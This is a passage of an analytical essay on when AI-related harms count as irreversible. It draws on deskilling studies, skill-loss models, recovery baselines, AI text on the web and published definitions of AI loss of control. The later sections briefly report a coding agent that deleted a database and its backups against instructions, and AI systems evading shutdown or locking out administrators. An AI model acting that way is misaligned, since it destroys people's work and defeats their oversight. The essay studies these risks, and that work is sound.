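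The disturbance time in the study was at most a few months. The study has no measure of recovery time, because the doctors kept using AI on other days throughout, so it can't show whether the loss was irreversible under the ratio test. With k = 2, a loss that took three months would be irreversible if recovery took more than six.

### After the AI is withdrawn

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring recovery. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

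| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. The less experienced group's rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors.

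This is reassuring about permanent damage, but it doesn't measure recovery, because nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase. Their unaided skill may have fallen and come back, or it may never have fallen. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI, and their results are consistent with that idea but don't test it.

Among the experienced doctors, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average one in the middle phase, so a loss that lasted two or three weeks would barely affect the average for the whole phase. The results also do not rule out a modest lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

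Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI arrived. They caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after exposure to AI. Researchers have therefore mostly not measured how long people take to regain skills lost through AI, and claims that such losses are irreversible depend on models.

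### A model with a very slow start

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that reliance on AI can cause a loss of skill that is irreversible in practice. In their model, H is skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. Learning slows as they approach mastery, and it is also slow near zero skill, because beginners have little to build on. The small number ε keeps learning from stopping entirely even there, and represents the ability to relearn from almost nothing, for example through education. The second term is forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more.

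Park and colleagues fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit gave a learning rate α of 0.013 and a forgetting rate β of 0.004. They set ε to 0.01.

They give the time scale of recovery from near-zero skill as 1/(αε), which is about 7,700 time units with these values. That is how long full recovery would take if H kept growing at its initial speed, which is αε, or 0.00013, per unit with no skill and no delegation. But learning speeds up as skill returns. It is already about twice as fast when H reaches 0.01, and about 25 times as fast at 0.5.

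Solving the equation with delegation held at zero gives the time needed to get from no skill to any level H:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

| Skill regained | Time units |
|---|---|
| 10% | 191 |
| 25% | 270 |
| 50% | 352 |
| 90% | 519 |
| 99% | 701 |

Half recovery takes about 350 units, and even 99% recovery takes less than a tenth of 7,700.

The paper's figures for recovery time conflict. Its supplement uses a learning rate of 0.05 and puts recovery from zero skill to half at about 2,000 units, which is again 1/(αε). The main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. Solving the equation with a learning rate of 0.05 gives 92 units for recovery from zero to half, or 78 if recovery starts from 1%, so only the main text's figure is consistent with the model.

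The ratio test compares recovery time with the time the loss took. At full delegation, skill halves every 173 units. With k = 2, the cut-off is 347 units, so regaining half the skill from zero, which takes 352, just counts as irreversible. But full delegation never brings skill exactly to zero. Falling to 1% takes 1,151 units, and returning from there to 90% takes only 465, so this much deeper loss counts as reversible. As with Lake Superior, the ratio test makes the greater damage look less serious.

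The horizon test depends on the length of a time unit. The unit is presumably a year, since PISA scores are dated in years, so half recovery would take three and a half centuries. That is irreversible over a career or a lifetime, but the loss would also be very slow. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. At these rates, ten years of full delegation would leave it with 96% of its skill. Getting from 96% to 99% would take about a century, but few people would describe a 4% loss as dependency.

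Other skills may fade much faster. Park and colleagues derive a forgetting rate of 0.02 per week for colonoscopy from the Polish study. At that rate, skill would halve in about 35 weeks. There is no comparable measurement of how quickly doctors relearn.

### An assumed parameter

The value of ε is an assumption, but as long as it is above zero, changing it affects recovery time much less than it affects 1/(αε). If ε were 0.001 instead of 0.01, 1/(αε) would rise tenfold to about 77,000 units, while half recovery from zero would take 531 units instead of 352. At 0.25, the value the paper associates with what an individual still remembers, half recovery would take 110 units. If ε were exactly zero, a society with no skill could never start to relearn, and slow recovery would become terminal loss.

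The learning rate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.008 to 0.038, which puts half recovery between about 120 and 570 units. The estimate comes from test scores recorded while internet use was spreading, not from observing people relearn a skill after giving up a tool.

The model contains hysteresis in how people decide to delegate, which a second equation describes. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too. Once everyone delegates everything, that state is stable at any level of AI capability, so people would keep using the AI even if it became worse. If the AI disappeared and delegation stayed at zero, however, skill would grow from any starting point, as the table shows. Park and colleagues state that removing AI does not restore skill once it has fallen below a certain point, but in their own equation skill does recover,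 slowly.

Park and colleagues also cite an experiment with students as early support for this threshold. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on exams without it, while those whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. Park and colleagues write that the second group "recovered fully", but that group's scores hadn't fallen, so the result can't show how recovery works. Elsewhere they more carefully describe the critical threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

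### A threshold that blocks recovery

In Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, withdrawing AI may not help at all. The model concerns adaptive capacity, z, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it through exploration, s, which includes diagnosing problems, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. Both run from 0 to 1, and capacity changes at the rate

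dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Exploration builds capacity at a rate set by η, and capacity decays at a rate set by ρ when people stop exploring. The exponent γ sets how much building new capacity depends on existing capacity. Battu's example uses η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2. Exploration is 0.85 without AI and falls to 0.25 at maximum AI use.

With γ = 2, the levels above zero at which capacity stays constant satisfy

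z(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s) / (ηs)

Without AI, the right-hand side is 0.15/3.4, or 0.044, and the two solutions are 0.954 and 0.046. The higher solution is a stable state, and the lower one is a threshold, like the ridge in the earlier example, below which capacity falls towards zero. As AI use increases, the two solutions move closer together until both disappear.

| AI use (0 to 1) | Exploration | Threshold | High stable state |
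|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.046 | 0.954 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.122 | 0.878 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.287 | 0.713 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.25 | None | None |

Suppose an organization starts at 0.954 and adopts AI fully. Its capacity reaches 0.046 after about 5.1 time units. What happens when it then gives up AI depends on how far capacity has fallen:

| Capacity when AI is withdrawn | Time to return to 0.90 |
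|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.2 units |
| 0.10 | 5.7 units |
| 0.05 | 20 units |
| 0.04 | Never |

In the last row, the organization works exactly as it did before AI, but its capacity keeps falling, which is hysteresis. An observer might have trouble recognizing this because capacity changes very slowly on both sides of the threshold. Two units after withdrawal, an organization that started at 0.05 would be at about 0.051, and one that started at 0.04 would be at about 0.038. With any noise in the measurements, a recovery that takes 20 units would look the same as no recovery.

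### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold exists because Battu assumes increasing returns, meaning that γ is greater than 1. When γ is 2 and capacity is low, halving capacity cuts learning to about a quarter but decay only to a half, so below some level decay exceeds learning. When γ is 1, learning and decay shrink together, so if learning exceeds decay at low capacity, it does so down to zero. With γ at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, an organization that withdrew AI when its capacity was 0.04 would return to 0.90 in about 1.8 units. Battu notes that recovery is also smooth when γ is below 1.

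Park and colleagues' learning term behaves like the case where γ is 1, plus a small contribution from ε. That is why their model predicts slow recovery and Battu's predicts hysteresis. Whether switching off AI is enough to restore skill depends on how sharply learning slows when little skill remains, which neither paper measures. Battu describes the figures in the paper as illustrative, not calibrated.

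Increasing returns are more plausible for some skills than for others. Battu argues that rebuilding a weak capability often takes mentors, institutional memory and some existing competence. This argument fits a hospital department or an engineering firm, where losing the last few experts makes everyone else's practice less productive. It fits a single doctor less well, because colleagues and textbooks are still available.

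If the threshold is real, an organization below it needs an intervention to recover, but the intervention can be temporary. Suppose an organization with a capacity of 0.04 introduces apprenticeships and protected practice that raise exploration from 0.85 to 0.95. The threshold drops from 0.046 to 0.013, so capacity starts to grow. After about 1.4 time units, capacity passes the original threshold of 0.046, and the extra training can end.

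AI could provide the same push. The decline in Battu's model depends on AI replacing exploration, as when it gives people a finished answer. An AI system that asks a doctor for a diagnosis before showing its own, or offers several explanations to compare, might increase exploration. In the model, more AI use would then lower the threshold and raise the high stable state. The organization at 0.04 would not recover if it withdrew AI, but it would if it replaced that AI with a system that raised exploration to 0.95.

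Some evidence suggests that AI can build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but kept no clear benefit afterwards.

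Battu proposes an experiment that could distinguish slow recovery from hysteresis. Researchers would take AI away from people after different lengths of use, give them unfamiliar tasks, and randomly assign some to retraining. If everyone improved without retraining, though at different speeds, that would suggest slow recovery. If the people who had used AI longest improved only with retraining, that would point to a threshold.

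## Which earlier state counts as restored

Researchers who take AI away from doctors and wait for their skill to return have to decide what level of skill counts as recovered. It could be the detection rate the doctors had before the tool arrived, or the rate they would have now if it had never arrived. As with the lakes, the recovery time also depends on the quantity measured and the tolerance. Neither the ratio test nor the horizon test gives a result until someone specifies the baseline, the quantity and the tolerance.

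### Historical and counterfactual baselines

A historical baseline is the state before the disturbance. A counterfactual baseline is the state that would exist now if the disturbance had never happened. Take a quantity where higher is better. Let x(t) be its value t years after the disturbance, x₀ its value just before, and c(t) the value it would have had without the disturbance. The shortfall is

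- x₀ − x(t) with a historical baseline
- c(t) − x(t) with a counterfactual baseline

The two are equal if the quantity would otherwise have stayed constant. Suppose a hospital's unaided detection rate drops from 28% to 22%, about the same drop as in the Polish study, and the hospital then withdraws the AI. The table shows how long the shortfall takes to reach zero under three invented trends.

| Trend without AI | What happens after the drop | Recovery time, historical | Recovery time, counterfactual |
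|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1 point a year | Rises 2 points a year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Up 1 point a year | Rises 1 point a year | 6 years | Never |
| Down 1 point a year | Stays at 22% | Never | 6 years |

In the second row, the hospital regains its old rate but stays six points below where it would otherwise have been. In the third, it never gets back to 28%, but after six years its rate is no worse than it would otherwise have been. Using a historical baseline there would attribute to the AI a decline that had some other cause.

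Legal texts have used both definitions. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires a state that has broken international law to restore the situation that existed before the breach. The commission, a United Nations body that drafts legal rules, also considered the counterfactual definition but preferred the historical one because it avoids a "hypothetical inquiry" into what would have happened without the breach. The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 uses the counterfactual definition for water, species and habitats. Its baseline is the condition that would have existed without the damage, "estimated on the basis of the best information available".

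When an agent deletes a database and an engineer restores it within the hour, the historical baseline is easier to check than the counterfactual and usually gives the same answer. The historical baseline fails once other people have added work, as the snapshot experiments showed. For changes that take years, the counterfactual is usually closer to what people mean when they ask what damage AI did, but it is much harder to establish.

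### A climate with and without an overshoot

Climate researchers can use simulation to establish which state counts as restored. In *Emit now, mitigate later?*, Schwinger, Asaadi and colleagues (2022) used an Earth system model to simulate 400 years under several emissions histories. In the reference run, people emit 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon over the first century and then stop. In six other runs, they emit 250, 500 or 1,000 billion tonnes more, then remove the excess over a later century, so every run ends with the same net emissions. Removal starts either immediately or after a hundred years.

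An aspect of the climate counts as reversible only if it ends within the natural variability of the reference run. Schwinger and colleagues measure that variability as one standard deviation of the year-to-year fluctuations. The table compares the reference run with the two largest overshoots. All figures are changes from pre-industrial conditions.

| Quantity at the end | No overshoot (natural variability) | Removal starts at once | Removal starts after a century |
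|---|---|---|---|
| Surface warming | 1.70°C (1.54 to 1.86) | 1.75°C, reversible | 1.96°C, irreversible |
| Added CO2, parts per million | 187.8 (186.9 to 188.8) | 187.7, reversible | 184.8, irreversible |
| Permafrost area lost, million km² | 5.76 (5.43 to 6.08) | 5.77, reversible | 6.17, irreversible |
| Carbon lost from permafrost, billion tonnes | 26.9 (25.3 to 28.5) | 49.1, irreversible | 67.3, irreversible |
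| Sea level rise from warming water | 39 cm (38 to 40) | 46 cm, irreversible | 54 cm, irreversible |

The last column looks worse partly because those runs had a century less to recover before the comparison.

The choice of quantity matters most for permafrost, which is ground that stays frozen all year. When removal starts at once, the frozen area ends up almost exactly the size it would have been, because the ground freezes again as the air cools. Measured by area alone, the permafrost would count as fully recovered. But nearly twice as much carbon has escaped, and refreezing the soil doesn't put it back.

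For temperature, the result depends on the tolerance. Some earlier studies used two standard deviations instead of one. Using two here would widen the range for warming to between 1.38 and 2.02°C, so the same 1.96°C in the last column would count as reversible.

A narrow natural range can also make a trivial difference count as irreversible. Atmospheric CO2 in the model varies by only about one part per million, so a difference of three parts per million is enough to fail the test. The overshoot left slightly less CO2 in the air than the reference run. "Irreversible" here refers to a detectable difference, which may be harmless or even welcome.

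Under a historical baseline, neither overshoot would count as reversible on any row, and neither would the reference run, which ends 1.7°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate. Schwinger and colleagues list three reference states in the literature: a past CO2 concentration (usually the pre-industrial one), a chosen level of warming reached without an overshoot, and a chosen total of emissions reached without an overshoot. The first is historical, as was the starting point for the open loops in the previous section. They use the emissions total, arguing that a return to pre-industrial CO2 matters less for policy because nobody will be able to remove that much CO2.

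### Societies without an equilibrium

In climate science the two baselines are often close. The IPCC's *Annex I*, the glossary of its latest synthesis report, gives 1850–1900 as a common baseline for global warming because it is the earliest period with reliable observations from enough of the world. This choice is one of convenience, but it does little harm because without human influence, the average temperature today would probably be within a few tenths of a degree of what it was then.

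A society doesn't vary around a resting state in this way. Its population, prices, laws and habits would have changed between 2022 and 2026 even without chatbots. The years just before a technology arrives may also be unusual. For example, many schools were still recovering from pandemic closures in 2021, which complicates using that year as a baseline for judging whether AI has harmed pupils' writing.

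People rarely want to return to an earlier year, even when they could. Hardly anyone would count it as a recovery if medicine, wages and telephones went back to how they were before some invention. People who complain about a technology usually want to keep most of what has happened since and undo one part of it, so the state they want is a counterfactual one.

Schwinger and colleagues had a reference run, which they repeated three times to help estimate its natural variability. Nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without ChatGPT, so researchers have to estimate both the baseline and the tolerance another way. They can extend an earlier trend, but the trend might have changed anyway. They can compare people who use AI with people who don't, but the two groups may differ in other ways. A randomized trial solves that problem for a few hospitals over a few months. It can't supply a control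 group for a technology that a whole society uses, because people who avoid AI still read what others write with it and compete with them for jobs.

A claim about recovery can still be useful if it holds across several plausible counterfactuals. If a hospital's detection rate is below every reasonable projection of the old trend, the hospital has not recovered, even though nobody knows the exact size of the shortfall. If the rate is above some projections and below others, nobody can say whether the hospital has recovered.

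### Is every change in history irreversible?

One objection is that "irreversible" would apply to everything whichever baseline is used, as it does in Planck's sense, and so couldn't distinguish one case from another. The past never returns in full, which is why Sunstein calls any loss irreversible in a sense. A counterfactual baseline has the same problem, because the world that would have existed also differs from the actual one in countless details. If a telephone network fails for an hour, some people miss calls, make other plans and meet people they would never have met. Repairing the network doesn't undo those changes.

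The objection succeeds if recovery requires the whole earlier state to return. The reply is that recovery requires only selected functions to return. The telephone network has recovered when people can make calls as reliably as before, even if the outage changed whom they met.

In a separate entry from the one on irreversibility, the IPCC defines resilience as the capacity of social, economic and ecological systems to cope with a disturbance by responding or reorganizing in ways that maintain "their essential function, identity and structure". This definition describes how a system copes, but it can be adapted to decide when a system has recovered. It suits human systems because it doesn't count every change as a loss.

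Suppose a hospital's doctors have lost the ability to read scans unaided:

- The function returns if the hospital again finds disease as often as it should.
- The identity returns if doctors are again responsible for the diagnosis.
- The structure returns if the hospital again has people who can read scans and teach others to do it.

Buying a better AI system might restore the function without changing the other two. Whether the hospital has recovered then depends on how one defines the function. It has recovered if the function is "patients get a correct diagnosis", but not if it is "patients get a correct diagnosis when the computers are down".

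This freedom weakens the reply, because a company that wants to report a recovery can choose a function that its product never damaged. Naming the functions before measuring them makes this harder, as does consulting the people who relied on them. Comparing identity and structure can also expose a replacement that does the same job but leaves people dependent on a single supplier.

The Environmental Liability Directive shows that a functional standard can work in law. For contaminated land, unlike water and wildlife, recovery means removing any significant risk to human health, given the land's current or approved use, so the soil under a car park doesn't have to regain its old chemistry. The directive also has a tolerance like the one in the overshoot study. Regulators need not treat damage to a species or habitat as significant if it is smaller than normal natural fluctuations.

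### AI-written text on the web

All of these choices are hard to make for text on the public web. People had written nearly all of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers have since estimated how much that share has changed by using detectors, which look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive, another web archive. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports the company Graphite's count of new articles.

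| Source | What it measured | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All sampled pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Axios | New articles | Late 2024 to 2025 | About half |

The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The share of all pages is far lower than the share of new ones because the web holds many pages that predate ChatGPT. The two figures of about a third support each other less than they seem to, because both studies used detectors from one company, Pangram. The Pew Research Center, which published the first study, also notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that those pages are not a random sample.

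The detector sets a lower limit on the tolerance. In 2021, it already flagged about 1% of pages with .com addresses, presumably most of them by mistake. It would therefore still flag about 1% of pages on a web that had lost all its AI text, so this method could not confirm a recovery to below that level.

What recovery would mean depends on the baseline:

- **The earlier text.** Archives still hold exact copies of the pages they saved before ChatGPT. Anyone who wants that text can download it, so the recovery time is hours or days.
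- **The earlier share.** The live web would have to return to almost no AI text, as in 2022.
- **The counterfactual web.** This is everything people would have written since 2022 if the tools had not existed. No archive holds it, because nobody wrote it.

Rainey's formula for lakes can be used to estimate roughly how long the earlier share would take to return. If people stopped publishing AI text tomorrow, the web stayed the same size, and new human-written pages replaced old pages at random, the share would fall from 10% to 1% after 2.3 times the average life of a page. If a page lasts ten years on average, which is only an assumption, recovery would take 23 years. With k = 2, the change would be irreversible over a horizon of ten years and reversible over a horizon of 20. If no page ever disappeared, the web would have to grow to ten times its present size for the share to fall to 1%.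 Publication hasn't stopped, and the share on .com pages rose from 5.5% in early 2025 to 9.4% in early 2026.

If the restored state is the web as it would have been without AI text, the recovery time is infinite. Filtering out AI text can't recreate that web, because it removes pages without supplying the ones people would have written in their place. Filters also make mistakes, and Dolezal and colleagues warn that detection is sometimes impossible, for instance when a text is very short. University and government pages are the closest to untouched, with only about 1% flagged in early 2026, but they cover different subjects from the rest of the web, so they can't substitute for it.

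Asking about functions gives more useful answers:

| What someone needs from the web | Evidence of loss | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of how people wrote before ChatGPT | None, where archives saved the pages | A download |
| Accurate information | No significant decline found | Nothing, so far |
| A wide range of ideas | AI pages are 33% more similar in meaning to each other than other pages are | Less AI text, or more varied AI text |
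| Recent text that is certainly human | Over a third of dated new pages flagged | Proof of human authorship for new text, but nothing for the years already past |

The evidence on accuracy and variety comes from Dolezal and colleagues, who compared 33 monthly samples. With so few samples, they could have missed a small decline in accuracy. The link between more AI text and less variety is only a correlation over time, and other things about the web also changed in those years.

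A linguist who studies how people wrote in 2020 has therefore lost almost nothing, but a company that wants to train a model on human writing about the events of 2025 has lost something it can't fully recover. Calling the spread of AI text "irreversible" without naming the function would be right for the company but wrong for the linguist.

### Restoration and compensation

When a loss can't be undone, people often ask for something in its place, and human-rights standards for business distinguish this substitute from undoing the loss. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". The United Nations' interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines a harm as irremediable to the extent that nobody can return its victims to their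 earlier position or an equivalent one.

This standard differs from the IPCC's in several ways. It concerns people, counts deliberate repair, and is a matter of degree. It is functional, since an equivalent situation counts as restored. Its baseline is historical. It has no time scale, so it doesn't determine whether a harm that takes 40 years to put right is more irremediable than one that takes a week.

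The guide counts money only to the extent that it can restore the earlier situation. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a family's benefits for eight months. Paying the arrears restores the lost income. If the family was evicted, a payment might get them an equivalent home. If they couldn't afford the journey to a grandmother's funeral, a payment could compensate them but not restore the chance to attend.

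A company can owe a remedy for an "irremediable" harm, one it can't reverse, because the guide counts apologies, compensation and fines as forms of remedy. The International Law Commission takes a similar approach to states. Restoration comes first, and compensation takes over where restoration is materially impossible or would be a wildly disproportionate burden. Political or administrative obstacles don't make restoration impossible, so under this rule a government whose own procedures made reinstatement difficult could not call the family's exclusion irreversible for that reason.

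A historical baseline can leave out what people lose while they wait for recovery. If the family's daughter missed eight months of school, putting her back where she was would leave her eight months behind her classmates. The Environmental Liability Directive calls environmental losses during recovery "interim losses" and requires polluters to make up for them with extra improvements to the environment. The longer the recovery takes, the more they have to provide. Kittel and colleagues express the same idea mathematically by measuring the total damage over a recovery.

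If full restoration fails, the directive also requires a similar level of resources to be provided, at another site if necessary. A company that needs recent human text could similarly pay people to write it. That might give the company an adequate substitute, but it would not change the public web for everyone else.

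## When the change removes the means of recovery

Restoring a family's benefits or a damaged wetland takes someone who can still do the work. In the cases so far where people undid the damage, they had not been harmed by it themselves.

The IPCC's definitions similarly assume that natural recovery processes survive the disturbance, because they are based on how long recovery takes. This is reasonable for most of the climate. The ocean, for example, keeps absorbing CO2 after people stop emitting it, although warmer water absorbs less. Extinction is a partial exception, because no members of the species are left to breed. Clearing a rainforest that produces some of its own rain is a milder case, because it leaves less rain for the seedlings.

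Some possible AI outcomes would weaken or remove the people and institutions needed for recovery. The PocketOS agent removed a means of recovery on a small scale when it deleted the backups along with the database, but Railway, an outsider, could still recover the data. The larger the damaged system, the fewer outsiders there are to help. A hospital that has lost a skill can hire teachers from another hospital, but if humanity as a whole lost a skill, there would be no outsiders to teach it.

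People have also removed the means of recovery on purpose. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Historians can still describe what the Cathars believed, but no congregation was left to revive the faith.

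### Recovery as a chance event

Nobody can give a fixed recovery time for something like a country regaining control of its institutions. It is more realistic to treat recovery as an event that has some chance of happening each year. Let h be that yearly chance, given that recovery hasn't happened yet. If h stays constant, then

probability of no recovery by year T = e^(−hT)

and the mean recovery time is 1/h. (Strictly, h is a rate, but for small values the two are almost equal.) At 1% a year, the mean is 100 years, half of all cases recover within 69 years, and 37% remain unrecovered after a century. The curve has the same shape as Rainey's curve for a lake, with unrecovered cases in place of pollution.

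A constant h means that the disturbance leaves the means of recovery intact. A society that has failed to recover for 80 years has the same chance in year 81 as it had in year 1. Suppose instead that the means wear away as experts retire and records disappear. If h starts at 5% and decays with a time constant of 20 years, then

h(t) = 0.05 · e^(−t/20)

The yearly chance of recovery is 1.8% after 20 years and 0.03% after a century. Added up over all time, it comes to 0.05 × 20 = 1, so e^(−1), or 37%, of cases never recover.

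| Year | Unrecovered, constant 1% | Unrecovered, constant 5% | Unrecovered, 5% and decaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 67% |
| 20 | 82% | 37% | 53% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Almost none | 37% |

A constant 1% yearly chance of recovery leaves the same share of cases unrecovered after a century as a yearly chance that starts at 5% and decays. Over the next four centuries, nearly all of the remaining cases recover if the chance is constant, but almost none do if it decays.

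When the chance of recovery decays over time, more than a third of cases never recover, so the mean recovery time is infinite. But half of all cases recover within 24 years, and those that recover take 15 years on average.

Both IPCC tests require a single recovery time, so the result depends on whether that time is the mean or the median. With the infinite mean, the change is irreversible under both tests. With the median of 24 years, k = 2 and a horizon of 20 years, it is reversible under the horizon test, and also under the ratio test if the disturbance took at least 12 years.

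Using the probability that recovery takes longer than the cut-off avoids this choice. With the same k and horizon, the cut-off is 40 years, and the probability is 67% for a constant 1% chance of recovery, 14% for a constant 5% chance, and 42% for the decaying chance. Grinsztajn and colleagues' φ_K is the complementary measure, the probability of return within K steps.

Under the ratio test, a slower disturbance makes a change more likely to count as reversible, but a slow disturbance can also remove the means of recovery. If a profession hands its work over to AI over 40 years, most of the people who remember working without it will have retired by the end.

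Waiting also makes recovery less likely when the chance decays. If nobody attempts recovery for the first 20 years, the share of cases that never recover rises from 37% to 69%. Doubling the time constant to 40 years cuts that share from 37% to 14%, as does doubling the initial chance to 10%, so preserving the means of recovery helps as much as starting with more of them. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured h for a society-wide AI failure.

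### Whether lost control can return

Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether people could regain it. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international group of experts, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published six months later, still uses "no clear path".

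The older wording, "no clear path," depends on what people know at the time. Grigorev had no clear path to recovering the course database until AWS staff found a snapshot. The 2026 definition depends on what recovery would take, even if no one has found a way yet. It also covers cases in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had asked whether the older wording covered such cases.

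The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has no such condition. It refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a loss that could last a minute or forever. The table compares these definitions with one from the research organization RAND that Stix and colleagues also quote.

| Definition | What happens | How hard it must be to regain control |
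|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | No clear path |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Extremely costly or impossible |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control | No clear path |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No condition |
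| RAND | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with possibly catastrophic results | No condition |

None of the five mentions a duration. Under the 2026 wording, a loss of control that lasted a weekend would count if ending it meant shutting down half the world's data centres, while one that lasted 30 years because nobody noticed it might not count if it would have cost little to end. Neither "extremely costly" nor the IPCC's "substantially longer" has a number attached.

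The Code of Practice, read literally, already covers ordinary accidents. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters intended this, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

The definitions also differ in what happens to the means of recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It lists evading people's attempts to regain control among the capabilities this would require. In such a case the disturbance itself keeps h low, unlike an oil spill, which can be hard to clean up but doesn't react to the cleanup.

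The Singapore Consensus also includes passively ceding control. People who tried to take control back would meet no resistance, but after years of delegation they might no longer know how to do the work, as in Battu's model of an organization that has fallen below its threshold.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, even if no AI system gains it. Suppose faulty AI systems brought down a country's payment and telephone networks. The government could direct very little, even though nothing had taken its place, and switching off the AI wouldn't restore the networks.

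### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the risks of AI and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed those 12 on a graph with two axes:

- Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly.
- Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever damaging process it has started.

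Persistence concerns how hard a harm is to stop, not how long the damage takes to repair. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which leaves the fallen ones lying down. An engineered pandemic that doctors contained within months would have low persistence, even though the deaths could not be undone. An AI system could resist shutdown for years, and so have high persistence, but leave little to repair afterwards.

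Each axis runs from 0 to 100, but the units are arbitrary. A score comes from the estimated damage in dollars:

score = 100 · log(damage) / log($550 trillion)

A score of 0 therefore stands for damage of one dollar and 100 for $550 trillion. The midpoint of 50 is only about $23 million, because every ten points multiplies the damage by roughly 30. The 12 scenarios start at $30 billion, or a score of 71, so they all fall in the top third of the scale.

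Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for both axes because the scenarios gave too little detail to measure persistence separately, so every scenario has equal scores for severity and persistence. The graph can't show a severe event that people stopped quickly or a mild one that nobody could stop, the cases where a second axis would be most useful. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may not be the perfect proxy.

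They divide the graph into three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | 4 |

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, or a score of 62. The dollar figure is a threshold the US government used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports operate very slowly until people take the systems offline, and recovery takes a long time.

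The degrees help separate an accident from a catastrophe, but they combine size with permanence. If an agent destroyed an archive worth far less than $1.4 billion, the loss would count as a deviation even though it was permanent. The study also leaves out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them, because its effects are so uncertain. It is much harder to say whether people could recover from disempowerment than whether they could recover from extinction.

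### Institutions that could last indefinitely

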